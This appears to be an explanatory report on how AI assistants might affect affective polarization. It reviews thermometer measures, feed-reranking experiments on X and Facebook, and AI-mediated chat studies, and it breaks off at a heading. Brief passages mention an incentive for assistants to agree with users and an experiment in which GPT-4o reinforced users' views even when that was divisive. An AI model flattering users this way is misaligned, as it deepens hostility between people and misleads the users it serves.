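# Could conversational assistants raise or lower affective polarization across a population?

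## What affective polarization is and how it is measured

Affective polarization is the tendency of a political party's supporters to feel warmly towards each other and to dislike and distrust supporters of the opposing party. The usual definition comes from *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (Iyengar and Westwood, 2015), which is about Republicans and Democrats in the United States, and most of the evidence is still American. Researchers call the party a person supports the inparty and the party they oppose the outparty. Americans' dislike of the outparty has grown for more than forty years, and it now affects friendships, dating and whom people want their children to marry.

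Explanations for the growth in affective polarization usually start with the parties, which have moved apart, and with the media, including cable news, the internet and social media. Druckman, Green and Iyengar (2023) reviewed that work in *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* and concluded that the newer information environment does contribute, though the effect looks small. Conversational assistants (general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which answer in dialogue) are a more recent possible cause, and an unusual one because they could plausibly either raise or lower polarization. The same system might correct a user's false belief about the other party in one conversation and agree with an insult about its voters in another.

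### Disagreement, sorting and misperception

Issue polarization is how far apart, or how extreme, people's policy positions are. It can change independently of how people feel about each other. Two neighbours can disagree completely about abortion and still feed each other's cats, or want nearly the same tax rates and refuse to speak. Druckman and colleagues describe an American public that remains fairly moderate on policy, with more divergence among strong partisans. They also report a consensus among scholars that dislike between the parties has grown.

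Partisan sorting happens when party labels align more closely with other traits, such as ideology, religion, race or where people live. If a hundred conservative Democrats and a hundred liberal Republicans swapped parties without changing their opinions, the spread of views across the public would stay the same, but each party would be more uniform. American voters have sorted themselves in roughly this way since the civil rights era, often by changing their ideology to fit their party. Sorting probably increases dislike between partisans, since it leaves them with less in common with the other side.

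Misperception means factual errors about who the other party's supporters are. In a survey that Druckman and colleagues cite, respondents estimated that 31.7 percent of Democrats were lesbian, gay or bisexual, about five times the 6.3 percent found in the sample. They also overestimated the share of Republicans who are evangelical Christians by 20 percentage points. These errors are associated with feeling more distant from the other party, and correcting them seems to help. *Reducing Affective Polarization* (Huddy and Yair, 2020) describes an experiment in which accurate figures about the other party's make-up raised people's ratings of it.

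Huddy and Yair also tried to separate the effects of feelings and policy. Across two experiments, 937 partisans read an invented news story about a meeting between the Senate leaders of the day, the Democrat Chuck Schumer and the Republican Mitch McConnell. Versions of the story differed in whether the two men were warm or hostile to each other and, independently, in whether they reached a compromise on immigration. Warm relations reduced affective polarization among readers even without a compromise, while compromise itself did not reduce it. Policy may still matter, because an earlier experiment that Huddy and Yair discuss found separate effects of civility and of agreement on issues.

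### Asking people how they feel

The standard measure is the feeling thermometer. Interviewers for the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters, ask people to rate groups from 0 to 100. Ratings above 50 mean that respondents feel favourable and warm towards the group, ratings below 50 mean that they don't "care too much for that group", and 50 means they feel neither way, according to the instructions quoted in Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025).

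Subtracting the outparty rating from the inparty rating gives the affective gap:

gap = inparty rating − outparty rating

A hypothetical respondent who rates her own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. Her ratings are close to the averages in the *Election 2024 Report*, where Democrats rated other Democrats 75.9 and Republicans rated Democrats 30.3.

| Change in her feelings | Inparty | Outparty | Gap |
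|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| She warms to the outparty by 5 | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| She cools on her own party by 5 | 70 | 25 | 45 |
| She cools on both by 10 | 65 | 15 | 50 |

The gap falls to 45 whether she warms to the other party or cools toward her own party, but only warming makes her less hostile to anyone. If she cools toward both parties equally, the gap doesn't change, even though she now dislikes the outparty much more. So an assistant that made its users cynical about politics in general could look harmless or even helpful if judged by the gap alone. Looking at the two ratings separately, as Huddy and Yair did, avoids this problem. Other researchers use only the outparty rating, because nearly all the historical change has been in that rating.

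Trait ratings measure what people think the other side is like. Researchers ask how well traits such as honest, intelligent, selfish or closed-minded describe Democrats or Republicans, commonly on a five-point scale from "not at all well" to "extremely well". They then reverse the scores for the negative traits and average all the ratings. Iyengar and Westwood mention Republicans who see their own side as patriotic, well informed and altruistic, and Democrats as the opposite.

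In social distance questions, respondents rate how comfortable they would be with a close friend or neighbour from the other party, or how upset they would be if their son or daughter married someone from it. The scale usually has four or five steps, from "not at all" to "extremely". The marriage question is the classic one, and the share of parents who say they would be displeased has risen sharply in the United States, though not in Britain. Its weakness is that most respondents are answering about a hypothetical marriage. Real marriages across party lines are rare (9 percent of couples in a 2009 survey that Iyengar and Westwood cite were a Democrat and a Republican), but that figure also reflects where people live and whom they meet, so it can't be used to measure dislike.

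Some researchers measure affective polarization with games played for money, because people may not act on the feelings they report. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum with a stranger who has no say, and the researcher compares what people give to fellow partisans with what they give to opponents. In a trust game, the first player receives, say, $10 and may send some of it to a second player. The researcher triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. A first player who sends $4 loses it if the second player keeps all $12, so the amount sent is a fair indication of trust. In a public goods game, everyone chooses how much to pay into a shared pot, which grows and is then split equally. *Tribalism in America* used all three games with a representative sample of 1,210 Americans in May 2019, and found more partisan bias in behaviour than earlier studies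 had found in the Obama years.

Another measure doesn't rely on what people are willing to admit. Iyengar and Westwood had about 2,000 adults sort party symbols and words such as "wonderful" and "terrible" by pressing keys as fast as they could. People are quicker when a pairing matches an association they already have, so a Democrat should be faster when Democrats and good words share a key. The resulting scores correlated with the difference in thermometer ratings at 0.42, which means they account for about 18 percent of the variation in that difference. The measures overlap only partly, so a treatment that changes one may not change the others.

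### The American trend

In face-to-face and telephone interviews for the ANES, the average rating of the opposing party fell from 48, close to neutral, in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, the latest wave available. The pandemic ruled out in-person interviews in 2020. Ratings of people's own party have hardly changed since the mid-1970s. *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023) puts the affective gap at 24 degrees in 1980 and 51 in 2020. The share of partisans who rated the opposing party at exactly 0 rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 40 percent in 2020.

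Part of that rise comes from a change in how ANES conducts its survey. Until 2012, respondents always answered in person to an interviewer, and people soften harsh opinions in front of others. Those who fill in the questionnaire alone rate the outparty 6 to 8 points lower, according to Good Authority. Comparing the interviews of 1980 with the web surveys of 2020 therefore exaggerates the change. The fall from 48 to 26 isn't affected, because a live interviewer asked the question in both years.

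Tyler and Iyengar looked for other artefacts and found little. The ANES attracts more strong partisans than the General Social Survey, a broader survey with far fewer political questions. Reweighting the ANES to match the General Social Survey's mix of partisans reduces the gap's growth between 1978 and 2020 from 30.9 points to 29.3. They also ran an experiment to test whether an hour of political questions agitates respondents before they reach the thermometer.

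### Random assignment and standardized effects

That experiment is a compact example of the method behind most of the evidence on what changes partisan feelings. In May 2022, 500 Americans answered about forty political questions, and another 500 answered questions about their phones, their shopping and their leisure. Everyone then rated the two parties. Chance alone decided who got which questionnaire. This is random assignment, and its virtue is that two large groups drawn by lot will be alike on average in age, party, temperament and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the groups then differ by more than luck would produce, the treatment is the cause. Letting people pick their own questionnaire would ruin the comparison, because those who choose forty questions on politics are probably keener partisans to begin with. (The same difficulty dogs any comparison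 of people who use AI assistants with people who don't.)

The gap was 2.7 points lower in the political group, with a standard error of 3.0 and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −9 to +3. Political questions might raise the gap slightly, but they can't explain a rise of nearly thirty points.

Different studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardized effect, written d:

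d = (average in the treated group − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary. If outparty ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a treatment that warms them by 5 points has a d of 0.25. With a standard deviation of 25, the same 5 points would be a d of 0.20. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, though a small effect on a very large number of people may matter more than a medium effect on a few. An experiment with two groups of 500 estimates d only to within about 0.12 either way, so it could easily miss a true effect of 0.1.

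### Countries with more than two parties

In countries with five or ten parties, "the other party" has no obvious meaning. One solution is to ask respondents which party's supporters they like most and which they like least, and to subtract the second rating from the first. In the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?*, the political scientist Lars Erik Berntzen gives the example of someone who rates their own party 90 and their least liked party 10, for a score of 80. Berntzen and colleagues used this approach in nine democracies. In Brazil, they had to ask about supporters of Jair Bolsonaro instead of a party because the former president changed parties so often.

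The difference between a person's highest and lowest party ratings doesn't reflect the size of the disliked party. An alternative is to calculate the spread of the person's ratings across all parties, weighting each party by its share of the vote. Imagine a voter who rates three parties 80, 60 and 10. The difference between highest and lowest is 70 regardless of vote shares. If the parties have 50, 40 and 10 percent of the vote, the weighted spread (a standard deviation) is about 21. If the disliked party has 40 percent and the middle one 10, it is about 33, because far more people support the party this voter dislikes.

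*Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* compared measures on 2,174 people in Belgium and the Netherlands. The measures had a good deal in common, but their causes were not identical, and their links with the supposed consequences of polarization varied strongly. A result from one measure in one country may therefore not hold for another measure or country.

### What the answers mean

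Survey respondents rate parties more coldly than they rate the parties' ordinary supporters. According to Good Authority, this is probably because people asked about "the Democratic Party" think of politicians and activists more than the Democrat next door. The ANES asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans" until 1982, and afterwards about the parties. These two kinds of dislike should be distinguished, because disliking a senator may affect how someone votes, while disliking fellow citizens affects whom that person works with or dates. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2022) argue in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* that even questions about ordinary people can exaggerate hostility if they are vaguely worded, because respondents fall back on inaccurate stereotypes of the other side.

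Better wording, such as asking about voters and politicians separately, deals with much of this problem. But in an experiment, a chatbot could still raise thermometer ratings by getting people to picture a moderate neighbour instead of an angry congressman, without changing how they feel about either one.

Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. This is called a demand effect, and it is an obvious worry when someone has just spent ten minutes with a bot that speaks kindly of the other party. The best general evidence is reassuring. *Demand effects in survey experiments* replicated five political science experiments with over 12,000 participants and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. On average, this did not change their responses. But those were ordinary online survey experiments, and demand effects may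 be stronger after a long conversation with an obvious purpose.

*Social Desirability and Affective Polarization* (2023) drew on four surveys and found that, among partisans, disliking the other side is the socially approved attitude. So some people overstate their contempt to look like good Democrats or Republicans, while others understate it to look nice in front of an interviewer. These habits matter less in a randomized experiment than in a poll, as long as they are equally common in both groups. Researchers can further guard against them by using games played for real money and by measuring attitudes weeks later, in a survey with no visible connection to the treatment.

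### Whether lower animosity changes anything else

Much of the alarm about affective polarization rests on the idea that people who hate the other party will tolerate cheating by their own. *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) tests this in five experiments with 12,341 participants. Four of them used the trust game as the treatment. Every participant played second, for three rounds, against an apparent supporter of the other party, who sent either a large share of the money or nothing. The generous version warmed people's feelings towards the outparty by an amount the researchers equate with undoing three decades of growth in polarization, and it made them more comfortable with the thought of mixing with outparty supporters.

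The effects did not extend to support for democratic norms or to estimates of unemployment and Covid deaths under President Trump. They also did not change how participants judged their own member of Congress's votes after learning about them. To check that the result wasn't specific to the game, the fifth experiment used corrections of misperceptions and a reflection on a friendship across party lines. Broockman and colleagues sensibly suggest that general feelings about the parties matter little in real political choices because people have more relevant things to think about, such as the economy or the candidate's positions. The comparison of 25 depolarization treatments by Voelkel et al. (2024) supports the finding on democratic norms.

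The main counterevidence comes from outside the United States. In the nine-country study, Berntzen and colleagues told a third of their participants that supporters of the two camps have a lot in common, and asked them to write down at least three similarities. In the countries where the exercise worked, it warmed feelings towards the least-liked group by 3 to 10 points. In Britain, Germany, Poland and Sweden it also strengthened support for opponents' democratic rights. In the United States, feelings warmed by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant, and little else changed. Feelings did not change in France, Spain and Brazil, several attitudes worsened in Italy, and the exercise had no effect on support for aggression. Berntzen told the University of Bergen that too much polarization is dangerous, a somewhat stronger claim than these results support. Still, the study is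 a good reason not to assume that the American null result holds everywhere.

Another reason for caution is that Broockman and colleagues measured attitudes straight after the treatment, so their results don't show what ten years of steadily rising contempt would do. They also managed to reduce hostility much more than to increase it. In their review of democratic backsliding, Druckman and colleagues find little evidence that affective polarization directly causes it, but they suspect that polarization makes governing harder and think it worth reducing for that reason. On the American evidence, lower animosity seems to be a modest social good with no proven role in protecting democracy.

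### Justified conflict

Some scholars doubt that reducing affective polarization is always good. Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that groups struggling for equality often cause polarization because they threaten the standing of those above them. Black Lives Matter is their main example. They point out that the calmer past that polarization researchers look back on was also a time of white authoritarian rule in the American South, which both parties generally upheld. On this view, a campaign to make everyone feel warmer toward the other side can amount to asking people with a grievance to drop it. A milder objection, which doesn't depend on injustice, is that the parties now offer very different programmes, so a voter who cares about the outcome has reason to like the opposing party less.

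The objection is strong against treating a thermometer reading as a target, but weaker against reducing hostility that rests on mistakes. Someone who dislikes Republicans for what they want to do about health care has a reason, but someone who dislikes them for views that most of them don't hold is mistaken, and correcting that mistake doesn't weaken any just cause. Kreiss and McGregor themselves accept that polarization does harm once it destroys the tolerance that opposing groups owe each other. It therefore matters how an assistant makes users feel warmer toward the other party. Doing so by giving them accurate information about its voters is easy to defend, unlike steering them away from a real conflict of interests.

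### How an assistant could affect these feelings

The most obvious way an assistant could affect affective polarization is through conversation with the user. When people ask about an election or an immigration bill, the assistant may inform them, argue with them or tell them they are right. Any effect is on the user, so researchers can look for it by measuring that person's feelings afterwards.

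Assistants also write for their users, drafting posts, rewording angry messages and polishing letters to relatives. This mainly affects the people who read the text, who may not know that software helped write it, and a survey of the assistant's users would miss the effect. Assistants can also mediate between two or more people, for instance by suggesting gentler phrasings during an argument or drafting a statement that a divided group could accept. Mediation can change how people on every side feel.

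The last route is substitution, and it is the hardest to study. The effect of asking an assistant about politics depends on what the person would otherwise have done with that time. A dry, balanced answer may lower hostility if it replaces a partisan video, and raise it if it replaces a chat with a colleague who votes the other way. An experiment that compares the assistant with a blank screen, or with a conversation about cooking, can't distinguish between these two cases.

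## Social media feeds: what changing the ranking does to partisan animosity

Social media feeds, such as those on X and Facebook, are the nearest precedent for software that shapes what people read about politics, and researchers have run large field experiments on them. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, all from accounts the user follows. An algorithmic feed, the usual default, ranks posts largely by how likely the user is to click, like, comment or keep watching, and often includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Posts that attack the other party tend to get a lot of engagement, so critics suspect that this kind of ranking increases affective polarization.

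Researchers used to need a platform's help to test how feed ranking affects partisan animosity, because only the company can change its own algorithm. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues worked without X's help by changing the feed after it left X's servers. Their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the method in detail.

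### Reordering posts on X

Participants installed a browser extension, a small program that works much like an ad blocker. It came into play whenever they opened X's algorithmic "For You" page:

1. X sent a batch of about 35 posts, five of them ads, and the extension intercepted it before the browser displayed anything.
2. The extension passed the batch to the researchers' server, where a small language model picked out the political posts. The definition was broad and took in politicians, activists, social issues and current events.
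3. GPT-3.5, a larger model from OpenAI, checked the text of each political post for eight attitudes and gave one point for each it found.
4. The server moved the posts that scored four or more and sent the batch back to the browser. The detour took about three seconds when the page first loaded.

The eight attitudes come from Voelkel and colleagues' comparison of 25 treatments. Four concern the other party and its supporters: disliking them, avoiding their company, refusing to cooperate with them and dismissing facts that favor their side. Three are support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates and partisan violence, and the last is distrust of people in general. A hypothetical post attacking a Republican tax plan might score 0 or 1. One calling Republicans liars whom no decent person would befriend, work with or believe could score 4, enough to be classed as hostile in the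 experiment. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), a laboratory precursor that used a fixed set of posts, the model agreed with trained annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments at the same time. In one, the server moved each hostile post down the feed by its position times its score times ten. A post in third place with a score of 5 would drop 150 places, but users could still reach it by scrolling. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, mentioning concerns about censorship.

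In the other experiment, the server inserted extra hostile posts. The researchers couldn't search everything on X, so they used posts that X had recommended in the past 24 hours to other participants with the same political leaning. A Democrat would therefore have seen more of the hostile posts already circulating among Democrats. Each experiment had its own control group, whose members used the same extension but kept X's original order.

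The 1,256 people who finished were American partisans, two-thirds of them Democrats, who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 percent political. They joined in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. The extension only recorded a baseline for the first three days, then changed the treatment groups' feeds for the next seven.

### About two degrees in either direction

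The day after their experiment ended, participants rated the other party's supporters on the feeling thermometer. People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. People who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79. Both intervals nearly reach zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans.

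The two treatments were very unequal in size. Before the change, participants looked at an average of 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were hostile. The first experiment cut that exposure by 91 percent compared with the control group, or about 15 posts a day, and the second raised it by 23 percent, or about four. Oddly, adding four posts changed animosity as much as removing fifteen. This could be chance, since the intervals are so wide, but the server drew the added posts from the hundred highest-scoring ones available, so they were probably nastier than the average hostile post.

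Participants rated their current emotions from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. Anger fell by 5 points and sadness by nearly 4 when hostile posts moved down, and both rose by similar amounts when the server added more of them. Calm and excitement did not change. The differences in anger and sadness did not appear in the final survey, but the difference in outparty warmth did. This suggests the change in warmth was more than a passing mood, although the final survey measured emotions differently, by how often participants had felt them over the past week.

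Demand effects are unlikely to explain the result. About 74 percent of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

Piccardi and colleagues equate the shift of two points on a hundred-point scale with about three years of rising polarization in the United States, which makes it sound large. They didn't survey participants again later, so nobody knows how much of the effect lasted. They reply that a platform that adopted this ranking would apply it all the time. That is reasonable for a feed, as long as the effect doesn't wear off while the treatment continues.

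*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer treatment, which lasted up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants, who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer, kept their normal feeds or received one of five alternatives through a browser extension. Two alternatives moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. A third added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts that defied stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both sides.

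Averaged over all five alternative rankings, the affective gap fell by 1.5 points. The researchers' main index, which combined thermometer ratings with comfort about having friends in the other party, fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, so only part of the 1.5-point fall came from reduced hostility. Stray and colleagues compare their figure with the 2.1 degrees from the experiment on X, but that experiment's figure covers only warmth towards the other party. On that measure, the longer experiment seems to have had the weaker effect. Still, an effect that shows up over months is unlikely to be due only to novelty. The last survey took place while the new rankings were still running, so it is also unknown here whether the effect lasts after they stop.

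### Changing the order, the sources or the whole platform

Earlier experiments mostly made broader changes instead of targeting hostile posts. The best known are the studies that academics conducted with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US presidential election.

In the experiment reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. Their affective polarization did not detectably change.

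*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether echo chambers cause hostility. For three months, Facebook showed about half of 23,377 users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The share of posts from these sources fell from 54 to 36 percent. Most of the replacements came from sources with no clear leaning, and posts from the other side rose only from 21 to 28 percent. Neither affective polarization nor the extremity of users' views changed. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, which covered more than 60,000 users over six weeks, found that removing political ads made no detectable difference to polarization either.

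*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason, 2024) tested the most drastic change, taking the platform away. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid 27 percent of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election and the rest to deactivate for one week. The effects on affective polarization were close to zero on both platforms.

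Deactivation has had mixed results elsewhere. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, compare the 2020 experiment with three others:

- In the United States in 2018, people who gave up Facebook for a month became less polarized, on a measure that included policy views.
- In Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, people who left during the week that commemorates the Srebrenica genocide became more polarized against other ethnic groups.
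- In France in 2022, where Arceneaux and colleagues ran their own experiment with 2,246 people, leaving Facebook during the presidential election had almost no effect on feelings about parties or immigrants.

The pooled estimates centre on zero. In France, under 40 percent of those assigned to leave Facebook reported not checking it at all. The researchers in Bosnia suspected that people who stayed on Facebook saw expressions of contrition from other groups, while those who left spent the week sharing memories with their own group. The effect of leaving a platform may therefore depend as much on what people do instead as on the platform itself.

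Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the chronological feed in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, but without the company's help. They paid 4,965 American users to stick to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

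Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions to the right. They gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and became more sympathetic to the Kremlin's position on Ukraine, by about 0.1 standard deviations in each case. Switching it off changed none of these views. Neither switch detectably affected affective polarization, and a measure that combined it with partisanship moved by less than 0.005 standard deviations either way.

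### Why hostile posts made the difference

The simplest explanation is that the less targeted changes barely altered how much hostility people saw. Each experiment used its own definitions, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | What happened to the feed | Effect on feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, posts moved down | Hostile posts seen fell by 91 percent | Outparty 2.1 degrees warmer |
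| Piccardi and colleagues, posts added | Hostile posts seen rose by 23 percent | Outparty 2.5 degrees colder |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Uncivil posts fell from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of views | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | Political posts were 50 percent of the feed instead of 47 | None detected |

In the Facebook experiment, uncivil content fell by about one post a day. A friend's politics is a poor guide to what they post, which may be mainly about holidays and dogs. Only about 7 percent of the median American user's Facebook feed was political. Filtering by source therefore removes a lot of harmless material and leaves much of the contempt in place. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed users more political content but less incivility, and these effects may have offset each other.

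Low statistical power doesn't explain the contrast. Nyhan and colleagues calculate that their sample could have detected an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.027 in the six-month experiment.

But feeds must affect animosity through more than hostile content. In that six-month experiment, adding balanced news reduced the polarization index by about 0.04 standard deviations, about as much as promoting constructive posts while demoting insults. Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect, though the experiment was too small to show that any one ranking was better than another. Stray and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which Facebook users subscribed to news outlets from the other side, and polarization fell by about 1 point. So changing people's news sources can reduce polarization, perhaps when it shows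 them reporting they would otherwise never have seen.

### Duration, elections and people outside the study

On Facebook, seeing less content from like-minded sources for three months did not change partisan animosity, while on X, reordering the feed for one week did. Because the Facebook experiment ran longer, its null result is hard to attribute to short duration.

Another possibility is that the algorithms had their effect years before the experiments. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists. Followed accounts stay in a chronological feed, so switching back wouldn't remove them. This may explain why turning the algorithm off didn't change policy views. The explanation fits affective polarization less well, because it didn't rise when people switched to the algorithmic feed. Years of exposure might still raise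 it, but none of these experiments could measure that.

Election timing is another possible explanation for the differing results, but the evidence doesn't fit it well. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that opinions are especially hard to shift during a contentious presidential race, when people hear about politics from friends, television and everywhere else. Yet both experiments that changed feelings took place during the 2024 campaign, and the one on X in the summer of 2023, well over a year before the vote, found no change in affective polarization. A campaign could even make a ranking that demotes hostility look more effective than it would at other times, because there is more hostility to demote.

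The choice of participants is a more serious worry. The 2024 experiment on X excluded about a quarter of the people who completed its screening, because their feeds contained too little politics. About a third of the posts in participants' feeds were political. The same ranking would have much less effect on someone whose feed is mostly football. Platforms differ too. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, quotes a warning from the researchers Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker that "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

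All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals only. If a whole platform changed its ranking, people might also start to post differently. Stray and colleagues expect this to enlarge the effect, because less polarized users share less polarizing material and because politicians and journalists would have a reason to sound more constructive. This larger effect is still a forecast, and it is debatable because people who profit from contempt could learn to phrase it in ways that a classifier misses. Stray and colleagues' extension also couldn't reach phones, where most social media use happens. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, several members of the team are building feeds of this kind for users of Bluesky, a smaller network.

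### From feeds to assistants

The finding most likely to carry over to assistants is that tone and substance matter more than a source's political leaning. An assistant can cite equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing outlets and still describe one party's voters as fools. The experiments on X suggest that a small daily amount of such material could cool a user's feelings toward the opposing party by a degree or two on a feeling thermometer, and that removing it could warm them. They also suggest that most users wouldn't notice, so complaints and satisfaction ratings would be a poor way to detect the problem.

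The size of the effect is harder to generalize to assistants. A feed can only promote or bury what other people have written, whereas an assistant writes its own answer to one person and can address that person's exact grievance. A single answer could therefore raise or lower animosity more than a single post. But X showed participants about fifty political posts a day whether they wanted them or not, while an assistant mostly discusses politics when someone asks.

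A post is also evidence of what other people think. A Democrat who reads forty Democrats sneering at Republicans learns that sneering is normal on her side. If an assistant agrees with her own sneer, she learns nothing about what other Democrats think, though she may give its opinion more weight if she regards it as neutral. Feed experiments can't show whether learning what her peers think or getting agreement from a seemingly neutral source has the larger effect.

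The commercial pressures on feeds and assistants also differ. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, and that demoting them did not measurably reduce use of X. In the six-month experiment, time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and time on X rose by about 19. Platforms could apparently become less hostile without losing much usage. An assistant doesn't have to rank posts to hold users' attention, but its maker has a reason to please users, and so an incentive to have the assistant agree with them.

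Finally, a conversation with an assistant is usually private. The wider effects that Stray and colleagues hope for depend on users seeing each other's posts and on authors competing for attention, and neither happens in a private chat. An assistant's words reach other people mainly when a user passes them on, such as by posting a reply the assistant drafted.

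## AI as a go-between in political conversations and group deliberation

To study how AI can affect people other than its user, researchers have placed a language model between people who disagree. The two best-known systems, from 2022 and 2023, ran on models that are now long out of date. One suggested kinder wording to people arguing about guns, and the other wrote statements that a divided group might accept.

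### Rewording an argument about guns

Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 for *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023). They paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who thought the laws were about right or too strict, and each pair discussed the subject in an online chat.

In randomly chosen pairs, one person had help from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 offered three alternatives to that person's first message of more than four words before it was sent, and did the same on every other turn after that, whatever the tone. One alternative restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The person could send any of these, edit it or keep the original, and accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time. The partner saw only the message that was sent.

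The rewrites stayed on the same topics but contained more hedging, agreement and acknowledgement. Researchers call this style, which signals openness to the other person's view, conversational receptiveness. A hypothetical user who typed "Nobody needs a rifle like that" might have sent "I can see you want to protect your family, but I'm not sure people need rifles like that" instead.

The assistant benefited its users' partners more than the users themselves. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on how understood and respected they felt. Their democratic reciprocity, which is willingness to let opponents hold and argue for their views, rose by 2.5 points. The survey measured it with statements such as "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation". People who used the assistant didn't rate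 the conversation any higher, perhaps because their partners had no help being kind to them. But their reciprocity rose almost as much as their partners'.

In chats long enough for all four planned suggestions, the partners gained about 6 points in reciprocity compared with people whose unassisted chats lasted equally long. Only 44 percent of participants had a chat that long, which left about 233 people in each group. The comparison is fair if the assistant didn't affect who stayed, and checks by Argyle and colleagues suggest it didn't. Still, the 6-point figure is less secure than the smaller ones.

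Views on gun laws shifted slightly during the conversations, but no more with the assistant than without it. The researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no evidence that the gains had lasted. As with feed ranking, any fading matters less if the tool is always on.

Argyle and colleagues did not measure warmth toward the other party. They matched people by their views on guns rather than by party, so two Republicans could have ended up arguing with each other. Their questions about respect come closer to measuring partisan feeling than the ratings of the conversation do, but a person can dislike people and still defend their right to speak. The researchers describe reciprocity as a possible precursor to lower partisan animosity, which is plausible, but their experiment didn't test that link.

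### Helping people stay in mixed company

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) reports a closely related experiment on whom people choose to talk to. In it, 711 people in the United States discussed controversial topics in online chat rooms, usually three or four to a room. After each of four three-minute rounds, anyone could move to another room or start a new one.

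In some sessions, a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, suggested messages as people typed. Under "relational" assistance, the model received the opinions of everyone in the room and instructions to acknowledge others' points and find common ground. Under "individual" assistance, it received only the user's opinion and instructions to reinforce it, even if the result was divisive.

The researchers measured sorting by the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a room, on a scale from −1 to 1. Relational assistance reduced this correlation by 0.135 over the four rounds, a significant improvement on sessions without AI. Individual assistance had no detectable effect on it, but opinions in different rooms diverged faster than they did without AI. Only about 6 percent of participants ever changed their opinion, so the changes came almost entirely from which rooms people chose.

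Unlike the suggested messages, written advice did not detectably reduce sorting. In sessions added in May 2026, participants saw the relational strategy only as an on-screen instruction, with no suggested messages. Those sessions took place about nine months after the others, so this part of the comparison wasn't randomized. But the result fits how people used the tool, since they sent 96 percent of the suggestions they adopted unchanged. People may find it easier to accept a tactful sentence than to write one during an argument.

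Huq and colleagues liken individual assistance to the way many AI products already personalize text, though their instruction was blunter than most. Someone who asks an assistant to make her argument more forceful gets roughly this kind of help. Their main outcome was who shared a room with whom. This is a behavioural measure similar to the social distance questions in surveys, but it concerns opinion on one issue among anonymous strangers and doesn't show whether anyone felt warmer towards the other party.

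Another approach is to add an AI participant to the discussion. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot widened the range of arguments even when people knew it was AI. A wider range could correct a caricature of the other side, but it doesn't measure how warmly people feel toward that side.

### How the Habermas Machine works

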